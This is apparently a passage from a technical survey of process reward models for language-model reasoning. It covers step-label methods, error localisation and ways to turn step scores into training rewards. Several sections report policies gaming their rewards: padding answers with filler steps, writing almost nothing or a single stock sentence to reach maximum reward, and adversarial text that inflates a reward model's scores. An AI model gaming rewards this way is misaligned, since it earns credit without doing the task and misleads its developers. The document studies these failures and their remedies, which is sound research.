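| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Monte Carlo labels were the best of the three on the easiest problems and by far the worst on the two hardest sets, where the PRM trained on them found 12–13% of the errors. On OlympiadBench, that PRM also accepted only 41% of the error-free solutions, compared with 87% for the PRM trained on human labels. This fits the arithmetic above, since many correct steps on hard problems get a label of 0. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's own data, however, accepted 94% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions but found only 7% of the errors.

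The comparison between Monte Carlo and the model judge is better controlled because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, so some of their advantage may come from the data, although they gave better results with less than a third as many samples.

The three PRMs rank in the opposite order in the last column, and none of them beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. A PRM can score well on best-of-eight selection by predicting the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the step that states the answer, which suggests that these PRMs had partly turned into outcome reward models.

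Consensus filtering reduces label noise by keeping a solution only when the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the samples remained after filtering. A PRM trained on them was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels did substantially better afterwards.

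In the worked solution, the hard Monte Carlo labels show no error but a competent judge would mark step 3 as wrong, so the filter would discard the solution. That removes a false label, but it should also leave the training set with too few errors that a model can recover from. The filter also can't remove a mistake that both methods make, and it needs both sets of labels.

The finding that human labels are better than a model judge's dates from early 2025 and is based on only one judge. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports average F1 scores of 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 87.9 for o1-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. Neither OpenAI model was trained for the task. A judge as accurate as these two would probably produce much better labels than the one in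 Zhang and colleagues' comparison, at least in mathematics.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

All these procedures assume that the first reasoning step that looks wrong is the source of the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues give a medical example in which it isn't. The question asks what injures the insulin-producing cells of a 10-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 make plausible statements about genetic susceptibility and immune cells. The mistake becomes obvious only at step 5, which mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells" (furosemide is a drug, and beta cells produce insulin). A checker that read the steps in order marked step 5 as the error, but the annotated error is at step 2.

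Their method needs no training and looks in both directions:

1. Check whether each block follows from the problem and the earlier blocks.
2. Check whether it also supports the block that comes next.
3. Where a block passes the first check but fails the second, split that part more finely and check again.
4. Draw up a shortlist of up to five possible sources of the error, rewrite each one, and see whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.
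5. Choose the most plausible source, using the results of the rewrites.

The method helps more when an error carries through more steps before it becomes apparent. On an artificial task of adding up triangles of numbers, it scored an F1 of 98.4 on the smallest size, compared with 99.4 for a checker that only reads forwards. On the largest size, it scored 56.5 and the forward-only checker scored 46.6. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, where solutions are short, the gains were small, and there was no gain with one of the four language models.

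On 450 medical solutions, half of which contained an inserted error, the method found more errors than the forward checker but also raised more false alarms. With a 72-billion-parameter model, it found the source of the error in 38% of the faulty solutions, compared with 29% for the forward checker, and correctly cleared 72% of the sound solutions, compared with 80%. The correct label is the place where the researchers inserted the error, but mistakes that a model makes by itself may not have such a definite origin.

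Monte Carlo labels can place an error too late if the completer recovers from the original mistake, or too early if the completer makes a new mistake after a correct step.

### Learning the steps from the final answers

Jia and colleagues dispense with step labels altogether. They reason that a solution is only as strong as its weakest step, so a wrong answer means that at least one step is wrong. Their PRM estimates, after each step t, the probability pₜ that the solution so far contains an error. It then combines these into one probability for the whole solution:

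p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_T·p_T, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / [exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(p_T/α)]

Training compares p with whether the final answer was wrong. Steps with higher error probabilities get larger weights, especially when α is small. For the solution about the delegates, the trained PRM gave the four steps error probabilities of 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99. The jump occurs at the third step, which contains the faulty multiplication. The plain average is 0.55, while the weighted sum is 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.98 at α = 0.2.

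Taking the maximum error probability across steps is the most literal way to apply the weakest-step idea, but it failed in practice. The last estimate covers the whole solution, so a PRM can predict the outcome from that estimate alone. In a trial run, the error probabilities stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped, so the PRM had become an outcome reward model.

The weighted sum gives every step some influence on the loss. A correct opening step occurs in both successful and failed solutions, and the successful ones lower its error probability. Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the true labels minimise the expected loss, provided correct beginnings are not too much more common in failed solutions than in successful ones. They do not prove that training will find this minimum.

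The method averaged an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench when trained on Math-Shepherd's data without the step labels, using only whether each answer was correct. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored 27.8 when trained on the Monte Carlo labels and 30.8 with a reimplementation of OmegaPRM. Training on sampled step labels therefore did worse than training without step labels, although 40.2 is still well below what human labels achieved.

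One weakness is that a correct answer does not guarantee correct steps. Jia and colleagues simulated this by replacing up to 20% of the sound solutions in a cleaner dataset with faulty ones labelled as correct, and F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But ProcessBench found such faults in 32% and 52% of the correct-answer solutions to its hardest problems, well above the 20% limit in Jia and colleagues' test.

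Fan and colleagues also train on outcomes alone, but their PRM writes out its reasoning before it labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the step labels are correct. GRPO then reinforces the entire response. A PRM that finds the real mistake is more likely to reach the right verdict, so training should favour careful checking of steps.

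With 3,200 solutions, this raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. A related model that normally writes shorter reasoning improved from 63.8 to 77.7. When the second model gave its labels without writing any reasoning, its F1 rose by only 0.7 points, so the gain depends on the written reasoning.

This result is in tension with *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which concludes that step annotations are still particularly important for finding errors. The most likely explanation is that its PRMs score steps directly, whereas a model that can already work through a proof needs much less instruction on where the mistakes are.

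Outcome training can also fail unnoticed. In one 7-billion-parameter model, verdict accuracy kept improving while F1 peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to tell that a solution was wrong without working out why. They suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter, a test that requires no step labels.

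### Why agent tasks are harder

The same training helped much less on AgentProcessBench, though the accuracy figures reported there are not on the same scale as F1. The task is to find the first error in records of language models using tools over several turns. The reasoning model's accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, and the second model's from 42.5% to 45.0%.

Fan and colleagues explain the difference with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the step labels:

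information about the steps ≥ H(outcome) − H(verdict errors) − H(outcome given the steps)

Each H is an uncertainty in bits. The first is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge starts to reason, the second depends on how often the judge's verdicts are wrong, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known.

Suppose the outcome has a 50% chance of being correct, which gives 1 bit of uncertainty, and the verdict is wrong 5% of the time, which subtracts 0.29 bits. In mathematics the step labels nearly determine the outcome, so the last term might be 0.1 bits, and the reasoning must then contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps. If the last term were 0.7 bits, the bound would fall to 0.01 bits, and the judge's verdicts could be usually right even if its reasoning contained almost no information about individual steps.

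Agent tasks resemble the second case. Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest train ticket, but searches only one website and books the cheapest ticket there. Every action is valid, but the agent fails because it didn't search other websites. Fan and colleagues list missing actions, insufficient evidence and unproductive exploration as typical causes of failure, all of which can occur without any step being wrong.

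The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it, because the agent tasks also differ from the mathematics problems in length, subject and use of tools. The results were also uneven. A third model, with 8 billion parameters, gained 17.2 points of accuracy on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, but lost 3.2 points on HotPotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from several documents.

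## Turning step scores into a training reward

A PRM gives one score per step, but training requires a rule for converting those scores into credit. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the sum of the rewards from that point on. Suppose a correct solution has three steps, which the PRM scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. A padded solution has eight steps with a mistake in the fifth. The PRM scores the mistake 0.1 and the other seven steps 0.9 each. The correct solution totals 2.6 and the padded one 6.4, even though the PRM scored the mistake correctly.

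The credit for individual steps is just as misleading. In the padded solution, the scores from the mistake to the end add up to 2.8, so the mistake receives more credit than the first step of the correct solution, which receives 2.6.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) treats the rule for combining rewards as a design choice separate from the rewards themselves. Sums suit tasks in which steady accumulation matters more than the timing of any one reward. They are a poor fit for a calculation, where seven correct steps do not make up for a wrong one.

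### Policies that pad their solutions

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed the effect in training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO, adding a PRM's step scores to a reward for correct final answers. The PRM had learned from sampled continuations, as in Math-Shepherd.

The policy began to write more and more short steps. One problem asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The policy's first steps were "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97). Much later it was writing steps that were just "ready", "nothing" or a single emoji. The PRM scored these between 0.12 and 0.20, so each one still increased the total. The whole response earned a reward of 146.42, while a correct answer in the main experiments was worth 5.

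The table shows accuracy on the MATH test problems when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Answer check only | 30.6% |
| Answer check + outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Answer check + summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Answer check + clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Answer check + differenced step scores | 30.7% |
| Answer check + clipped and differenced step scores | 31.4% |

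The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell further after that. The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the answer check already measures exactly.

Simple corrections for length do not solve the problem. Subtracting 0.95 from each step's score before summing would give the correct solution −0.25 and the padded one −1.2, which is the right order, but an empty response would score 0 and beat both. Averaging the step scores also ranks these two solutions correctly, at 0.867 and 0.80, but a solution with 24 sound steps and one mistake would average 0.868, just above the correct solution.

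Policies exploit the way step scores are combined into a reward. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that included the average step score led policies to split simple operations into many tiny steps. Under another rule, which divided rewards by the number of steps, policies put the entire solution into one step. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) reports a similar failure on medical exam questions. When step scores were averaged, the reward approached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's.

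### Clipping and differencing

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two remedies. Clipping sets a threshold η and removes any reward for exceeding it:

clipped reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, all three steps of the correct solution receive 0. In the padded solution, the mistake receives −0.7 and the other steps receive 0. Filler no longer adds reward, but neither do good steps, so the clipped scores can only discourage bad steps. Each additional step also risks a penalty, which makes short solutions safer.

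Differencing subtracts the next step's score from each step's own:

reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k + 1

The last step gets no process reward, because the answer check covers it, and the step before it keeps its whole score. The padded solution's step rewards are then 0, 0, 0, 0.8, −0.8, 0, 0.9 and 0. For any step before the last, the rewards from that step to the end add up to that step's own score. The fourth step is therefore credited with 0.9 and the fifth, which contains the mistake, with 0.1. Each is also credited with the reward for the final answer. Adding more filler at the end cannot increase the credit for earlier steps.

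A model can still gain reward by substituting filler for real work, because an empty remark that scores 0.98 gets more credit than a difficult but necessary step that scores 0.8. Clipping the scores before taking their differences removes this advantage, since both steps then count as 0.

The researchers also tested the rules on a correct solution to a problem about baseball cards, adding nonsense steps, copies of a middle step or copies of the last sentence. Summing the step scores heavily rewarded nonsense and repeated steps. Subtracting a fixed penalty per step did not prevent this, and both this rule and dividing by length eventually favoured repeating the final answer endlessly. Clipping and differencing kept the totals bounded.

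The remedies prevent the collapse, but they add little to a plain answer check. When six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters chose the most likely token at each step, the combined method changed their accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with the answer check alone. When the models sampled their answers at random, it raised accuracy by between 0.4 and 1.8 points. The consistent improvement under sampling is mildly encouraging, but gains this small hardly justify training a PRM.

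### Potential-based shaping

The problem of exploiting intermediate rewards is older than language models. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general solution. Choose a function Φ, called a potential, that estimates how promising each situation is. Then add to the ordinary reward

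γ · Φ(situation after the step) − Φ(situation before the step)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training commonly sets γ to 1, and the addition is then the change in potential. The bicycle would pay back on the way out whatever it had earned on the way in.

For the two solutions, suppose the potential is 0.5 before any steps, equals the PRM's latest score after each step, and returns to 0 once the response is complete.

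| Solution | Added reward for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.4, 0, −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Padded | +0.4, 0, 0, 0, −0.8, +0.8, 0, −0.9 | −0.5 |

Filler earns nothing because it doesn't change the potential. The sum telescopes because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the starting value, as −0.5. That value depends only on the problem, so it is the same for every response. A reward of 1 for a correct answer therefore puts the correct solution exactly 1 point ahead, as it would without shaping.

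The same cancellation explains the guarantee. From any point in a response, shaping changes the expected return of every possible next step by the same amount, −Φ of the text so far, so the best next step stays the best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this holds even if the potential is badly wrong. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition to the reward, except one that only rescales it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environments.

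The form of differencing that Gao, Xu and colleagues use lacks this guarantee because its sign is reversed. Each step's credit is its own score, which depends on which step the policy chooses. Milestone bonuses also lack the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which course of action earns the most reward.

The guarantee covers only the original reward. If that reward is a learned score for the finished response that overrates confident nonsense, confident nonsense is still optimal after shaping. The developer can also introduce such a score by accident, by letting the potential keep its last value instead of returning it to 0. The totals then become 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the correct solution and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the padded one. The shaping terms in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*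 (2026) similarly add up to a learned score for the complete response. Because the terms telescope, a policy can't inflate that total with extra steps, but the final score may still be inaccurate.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that the discount in the shaping term must match the discount in the return, a further condition that is easy to break in practice. *SHAPE* (2026) varies the discount with the length of each segment of reasoning, so that progress made in fewer tokens is worth more. This preference may be sensible, but it can change which response is best.

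Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that it may, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated together with the policy. The disagreement matters less than it seems for language models, because the terms within a response still cancel as long as one version of the potential scores the whole response.

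Since shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, its only possible benefit is faster learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates of each action's value. In PPO, subtracting Φ of the text so far has the same role as the value model's baseline, so a potential helps only to the extent that it is better than that baseline. In GRPO with one total per response, shaping has no effect, because it adds the same −0.5 to every response in the group. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, applies its process reward at the level of whole responses, so it uses the theorem to justify the form of its reward without claiming the guarantee.

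*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential that rises along the sound part of a proof, drops sharply at the first error and stays low. Calculating it would require the true chance of success from every point in the proof, which nobody knows.

### Rewarding progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, adapt the idea of a potential by rewarding a step for how much it raises the chance of reaching the right answer. To measure this, they sample continuations from a second policy, the prover, before and after the step. The change in the prover's success rate is the step's advantage under the prover, or its progress.

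The success rate after a step is a poor reward for that step because it also reflects the steps before it. In one example, a step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that compares only success rates keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one. In reinforcement learning, rewarding a strong prover's success rate produced policies that only rephrased the question. A strong prover can solve the problem after any number of restatements, so each restatement earned a high score. Rewarding the change in success rate would have given each restatement a score of zero.

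The credit for each step combines two quantities:

credit = policy's chance of success after the step + α · (prover's chance after the step − prover's chance before it)

The prover has to differ from the policy. Ordinary training already compares the policy's own chances of success before and after each step, so using the policy as its own prover adds no information. A very weak or very strong prover almost always fails or almost always succeeds, whichever step the policy takes, so progress is close to zero.

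Setlur and colleagues recommend a simple way to make provers, which is to give the policy itself K attempts and use a checker to pick out any correct one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For example, if one attempt succeeds 40% of the time after a sound step and 20% of the time after a mistake, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6ᴷ after the sound step and 1 − 0.8ᴷ after the mistake.

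| Attempts (K) | Success after the sound step | Success after the mistake | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| 4 | 87% | 59% | 28 |
| 32 | almost 100% | 99.9% | under 0.1 |

Four attempts separate the two steps better than one attempt does, and 32 hardly separate them at all. This matches the researchers' finding that K = 4 generally worked best when they used progress to guide a search through partial solutions.

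The theorem gives two conditions for a useful prover. The prover's progress values must vary a lot among the steps the policy tends to write, and its ranking of those steps must not conflict too much with the policy's own chances of success after each one. Neither condition requires the prover to be stronger than the policy. The proof assumes exact values and a separate adjustable parameter for every possible step in every situation.

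The first test of the idea was a toy task in which a small network had to write ten tokens containing a hidden sequence of five. With a well-chosen prover, the network succeeded every time after 350 training iterations. Training on the outcome alone was about ten times less efficient. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave no benefit.

For mathematics, they used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained a verifier to predict the prover's success rates, using more than 300,000 partial solutions with 20 sampled continuations each. They then trained the policies with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Accuracy on MATH rose by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. Both gains were over 7% larger than with outcome rewards alone (over 6% in the abstract). The policies also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the iterations.

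The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though both soon became stronger than it. Policies trained on progress also kept more variety in their answers. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller model trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning. The progress-trained model solved more than the outcome-trained one at every number of attempts up to 128.

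These gains are much larger than those from clipping and differencing. But the sixfold saving is only in training iterations, and excludes the roughly six million continuations needed to label 300,000 partial solutions at 20 each. The coefficient α also needed tuning, though most values between 0.5 and 6 gave some improvement.

The method gives up the guarantee of exact shaping. Progress over a whole response adds up to the final outcome minus the prover's initial chance of success. However, Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, not that of later steps. If they included later progress, the prover's contribution would reduce to the final outcome minus a baseline, which adds nothing to an outcome reward except scale. Departing from the theorem therefore provides the useful extra signal, but it also creates a risk, because a step can help the prover while leading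 the policy into a method that it can't finish.

### Crediting steps with the lowest score

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep the PRM's scores but replace the sum with the minimum. Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its worst step, and Cheng and colleagues argue that training should optimise the same quantity. Their method, PURE, assigns credit as follows:

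- A step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score from that point on, which is the worst step's score.
- A step after the worst one gets 0.

To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE transforms the scores and then adds them up as usual:

transformed score = score · exp(−score/T) / [sum of exp(−score/T) over all steps]

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score, and a small T puts nearly all the weight on that score. At T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the mistake in the padded solution gets 99.8% of the weight. The transformed scores add up to 0.10 for the padded solution and 0.84 for the correct one, close to their minimum scores of 0.1 and 0.8.

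Scores between 0 and 1 cause a problem here, because the mistake would get 0.1 while the sound steps after it get 0. PURE's own PRM avoids this by giving wrong steps negative scores. Subtracting 0.5 from the example's scores has a similar effect. The mistake and the four sound steps before it then get −0.4, and the three steps after it get 0. The four earlier steps are still penalised along with the mistake, as they would be with an outcome reward.

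Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step response from training, whose first three steps plan the solution and whose other six carry it out. Under summation, the planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every solution step received a negative one, down to −1.24. Training on such credits teaches a policy to plan and never solve, which is what happened. One response to a trigonometry problem listed seven stages of a solution without calculating anything. Under the minimum rule all nine credits were negative and small, with the lowest, −0.32, at the first step that the researchers describe as wrong. (The response's printed calculation and answer are actually correct, so the negative scores look like errors by the PRM. The effect of the two rules on those scores is the same either way.)

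Three Qwen2.5 models were trained on about 8,000 competition problems, using a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K. When the PRM's step scores were summed, training collapsed at training step 25, even when some problems also had an answer check. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. Using the minimum score instead of the sum kept training stable for more than 200 steps. It also took about 30% as many steps as training on answer checks to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

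The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

| Model | Untrained | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Step scores, with answer checks on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as answer checks. (The paper reports an average of 49.3% for step scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five results in that row average 48.3%.) The mixture did best on all three models, but its 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less secure because 4.5 of those points come from one test, AMC23, where the difference was apparently nine questions out of 40. The figures come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they do not show what happened later in the run.

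More reward hacking appeared later. In the run on step scores alone, the process reward rose at training step 270 while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, because the policy had learned to output almost nothing. Every run without answer checks eventually failed in this way.

Another exploit came from the baseline that training subtracts from each step's credit. One version subtracted the average reward per step at every step, so a response with more steps lost more. PURE's PRM uses blank lines to identify steps, so the policy stopped writing them. One response worked out the median of a triangle in a single long block and gave √545 instead of the correct length, 30. Calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length removed this incentive.

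The minimum also does not discourage repetition, since copying a sound step leaves the lowest score unchanged. In a run with doubled process rewards and some answer checks, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses that still passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates.

A false low score does more damage under this rule than under a sum. If the PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of sound steps, 18% of flawless 10-step solutions and 55% of flawless 40-step solutions contain at least one such score. Short solutions therefore earn higher rewards partly because they have fewer steps that the PRM could score wrongly.

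### The two solutions under each rule

Calculating progress requires the prover's success rates as well as the step scores. Suppose the prover starts with a 50% chance of success. In the correct solution, this rises to 70%, then 90%, then 100%. In the padded solution, it rises to 70% after the opening step, stays there during the filler, drops to 10% at the mistake and ends at 0%.

| Rule | Correct solution | Padded solution | Effect of one more filler step on the total | Credit for the mistake |
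|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 6.4 | +0.9 | 2.8 |
| Sum after clipping at 0.8 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Progress under a prover | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Only the sum gives the padded solution a higher total. Differencing gives both solutions the same total, so it relies on the answer check to tell them apart. It gives the last step no process reward, but among the earlier steps it gives the mistake the least credit. The experiments used different models, step labels and comparison methods, so their results can't be used to rank the remaining rules.

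The rules also differ in how they score solutions that recover from an error. In the earlier problem about multiples of 3, the fourth step corrected a wrong sum. Rewarding progress gives that correction more credit than any other step. Taking the minimum gives it no credit because it comes after the worst step, and the solution scores as badly as if the error had remained. This is a serious drawback for models that reason at length and often revise their work. Rewarding progress handles such solutions better, but only if the prover is weak enough that the error makes it less likely to solve the problem.

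## Testing a step-level reward and tying it to the final answer

Every rule for combining step scores relies on the PRM to score the steps correctly. Developers can check this before a long training run. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, propose a series of tests and apply them to open PRMs from two families, Skywork and Qwen:

1. Edit solutions without changing their meaning. The scores should barely move.
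2. Corrupt the logic of solutions. The scores should drop sharply.
3. Search for added text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. The search should fail.
4. Train a policy on the score alone and track its accuracy. The two should rise together.

### Editing and corrupting solutions

For the first two tests, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways and checked the results. People reviewed the edits that changed a score by more than 0.5. The table shows the average change in score for the two PRMs with 7 billion parameters.

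| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Sentences reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

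Both PRMs pass the first test, but their results on the second are uneven. One example pairs a question about the length of a red rope with a solution about how far Jeff walks to work. Such a solution should lose nearly all its score, but the average loss was only 0.32 or 0.20. The paper's text describes Skywork as the more reliable PRM on unrelated questions, but the paper's averages suggest the opposite, so it is unclear which is worse. Removing the question is a weaker test, since a solution often repeats enough of the question for a reader to judge it.

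These failures also affect search, where no policy is being trained. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) give an example of a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. The PRM scored this step 0.973, and the search reached a wrong answer. To correct such scores, they find internal features of the PRM that are unusually active on such steps, and average the score with each feature present and absent. They report better accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, but they corrected scores only during search, not during reinforcement learning.

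In the third test, Tiwari and colleagues used the PRM's gradients to search for short pieces of text that raise its score when added to a flawed solution. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the text they found raised the average score of eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. With the two larger PRMs, the gain was never more than 0.07.

### Training on the score alone

The last test used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 (above 0.9 in the abstract), while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one correct answer on the year's 30 problems.

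A policy trained against the Qwen PRM reached a reward of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. It answered every problem with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Tiwari and colleagues score a solution under this PRM by its worst step, so this sentence scored well because it makes no mathematical claim that could be wrong. Policies trained with minimum-based credit and no answer check also ended up writing almost nothing.

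The Qwen PRM had resisted the gradient search, so passing that test does not guarantee that a PRM is safe to use in training. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, but the policy could leave the solution out.

To see how much of the Skywork reward came from style, they reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's 0.641, and the reworded versions 0.472.

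gain from training = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

loss from rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share due to style = 0.169/0.395 = 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content, but accuracy stayed near zero. Much of it may therefore come from features that survive rewording, such as an elaborate structure, rather than from better reasoning. The 43% may also be slightly too high, because rewording itself lowers scores a little. If it lowered them by 0.02 here, as it did with the larger Skywork PRM in the first test, the share would be 38%. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions as well would have measured this effect directly.

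The experiment used few problems, and they were so hard for this policy that accuracy was unlikely to rise much under any reward. It also tested only one small policy, trained with a PRM but no outcome reward, and included no comparison run rewarded by answer checks. It shows that a PRM's score can rise a lot without answers improving, but not how often this would happen with a reward that combined PRM scores and answer checks. A developer repeating the test should include problems that the policy already solves perhaps a third of the time, so that accuracy can rise or fall.

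### Updating the step scores from final answers

When final answers can be checked, the results can be used to label training data for the PRM as well as to reward the policy. DeepSeek had objected that retraining a PRM complicates the whole process, and collecting new step labels at every update would be far too slow. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that avoids step labels by training the PRM only on whether final answers are right.

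This PRM is itself a language model. Writing π₁ for its probabilities and π₀ for the reference policy's,

reward for a token = β · [ln π₁(token | text so far) − ln π₀(token | text so far)]

At β = 0.05, the value they used, a token with a probability of 0.6 under the PRM and 0.2 under the reference policy receives a reward of 0.055. A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 receives −0.080. The formula resembles the per-token KL penalty, but it compares the PRM, rather than the policy in training, with the reference policy, and the result is added to the reward instead of subtracted.

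The token rewards add up to a score R for the whole response. Training treats σ(R) as the probability that the answer is correct, and minimises

loss = −ln σ(R) for a correct answer, −ln(1 − σ(R)) for a wrong one

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, explain why this also produces scores for steps, although the loss contains no step labels. At any point in a response,

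token rewards so far = β · ln(average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's continuations)

The proof starts from the definition of exp(R/β), which is the whole response's probability under the PRM divided by its probability under the reference policy. Averaging this ratio over continuations sampled from the reference policy cancels the reference policy's probabilities for the rest of the response. The PRM's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1, so only the ratio for the text so far remains.

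Suppose the reference policy has two equally likely ways to continue, with final scores of 0.1 and −0.1. At β = 0.05 the running total is 0.066, which is between the average score, 0, and the higher score, 0.1. The average and the higher score correspond to the soft and hard labels that other methods estimate by sampling continuations. Yuan and colleagues calculate that collecting sampled step labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. The running total reflects only the PRM's own scores, so if the PRM is wrong about finished responses, its step scores will be wrong too.

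PRIME repeats five operations:

1. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and a program checks the answers.
2. The system drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The PRM gives every token a reward.
4. The PRM trains on the same responses, labelled by the answer check.
5. The policy trains on the token rewards and the outcome reward together.

PRIME calculates a token's credit by adding two terms. The first is the sum of the token rewards from that point on, with an average taken from the other responses to the same prompt subtracted from each. The second is the response's advantage on the answer check. Summing rewards is the rule that led policies to pad their solutions, but PRIME should be less vulnerable because its PRM keeps learning. If padded responses start to earn high scores but end in wrong answers, the next updates lower those scores.

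Cui and colleagues used PRIME to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and programming. After 240 steps, the model averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the same algorithm with answer checks alone and 28.8% before reinforcement learning. Part of the lead at any one checkpoint may be chance, since PRIME's average was 36.8% at step 80 and 36.5% at step 160. After 592 steps, it was 43.9%. On the training problems, PRIME reached the outcome-only run's final reward in 40% as many steps.

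Updating the PRM was important. Cui and colleagues also tried a PRM trained beforehand on extra responses, both with and without updates during the run. The best results came from a PRM that started as a plain copy of the initial policy and learned during the run. This agrees with earlier evidence that fresh labels matter, and here getting them took no extra work.

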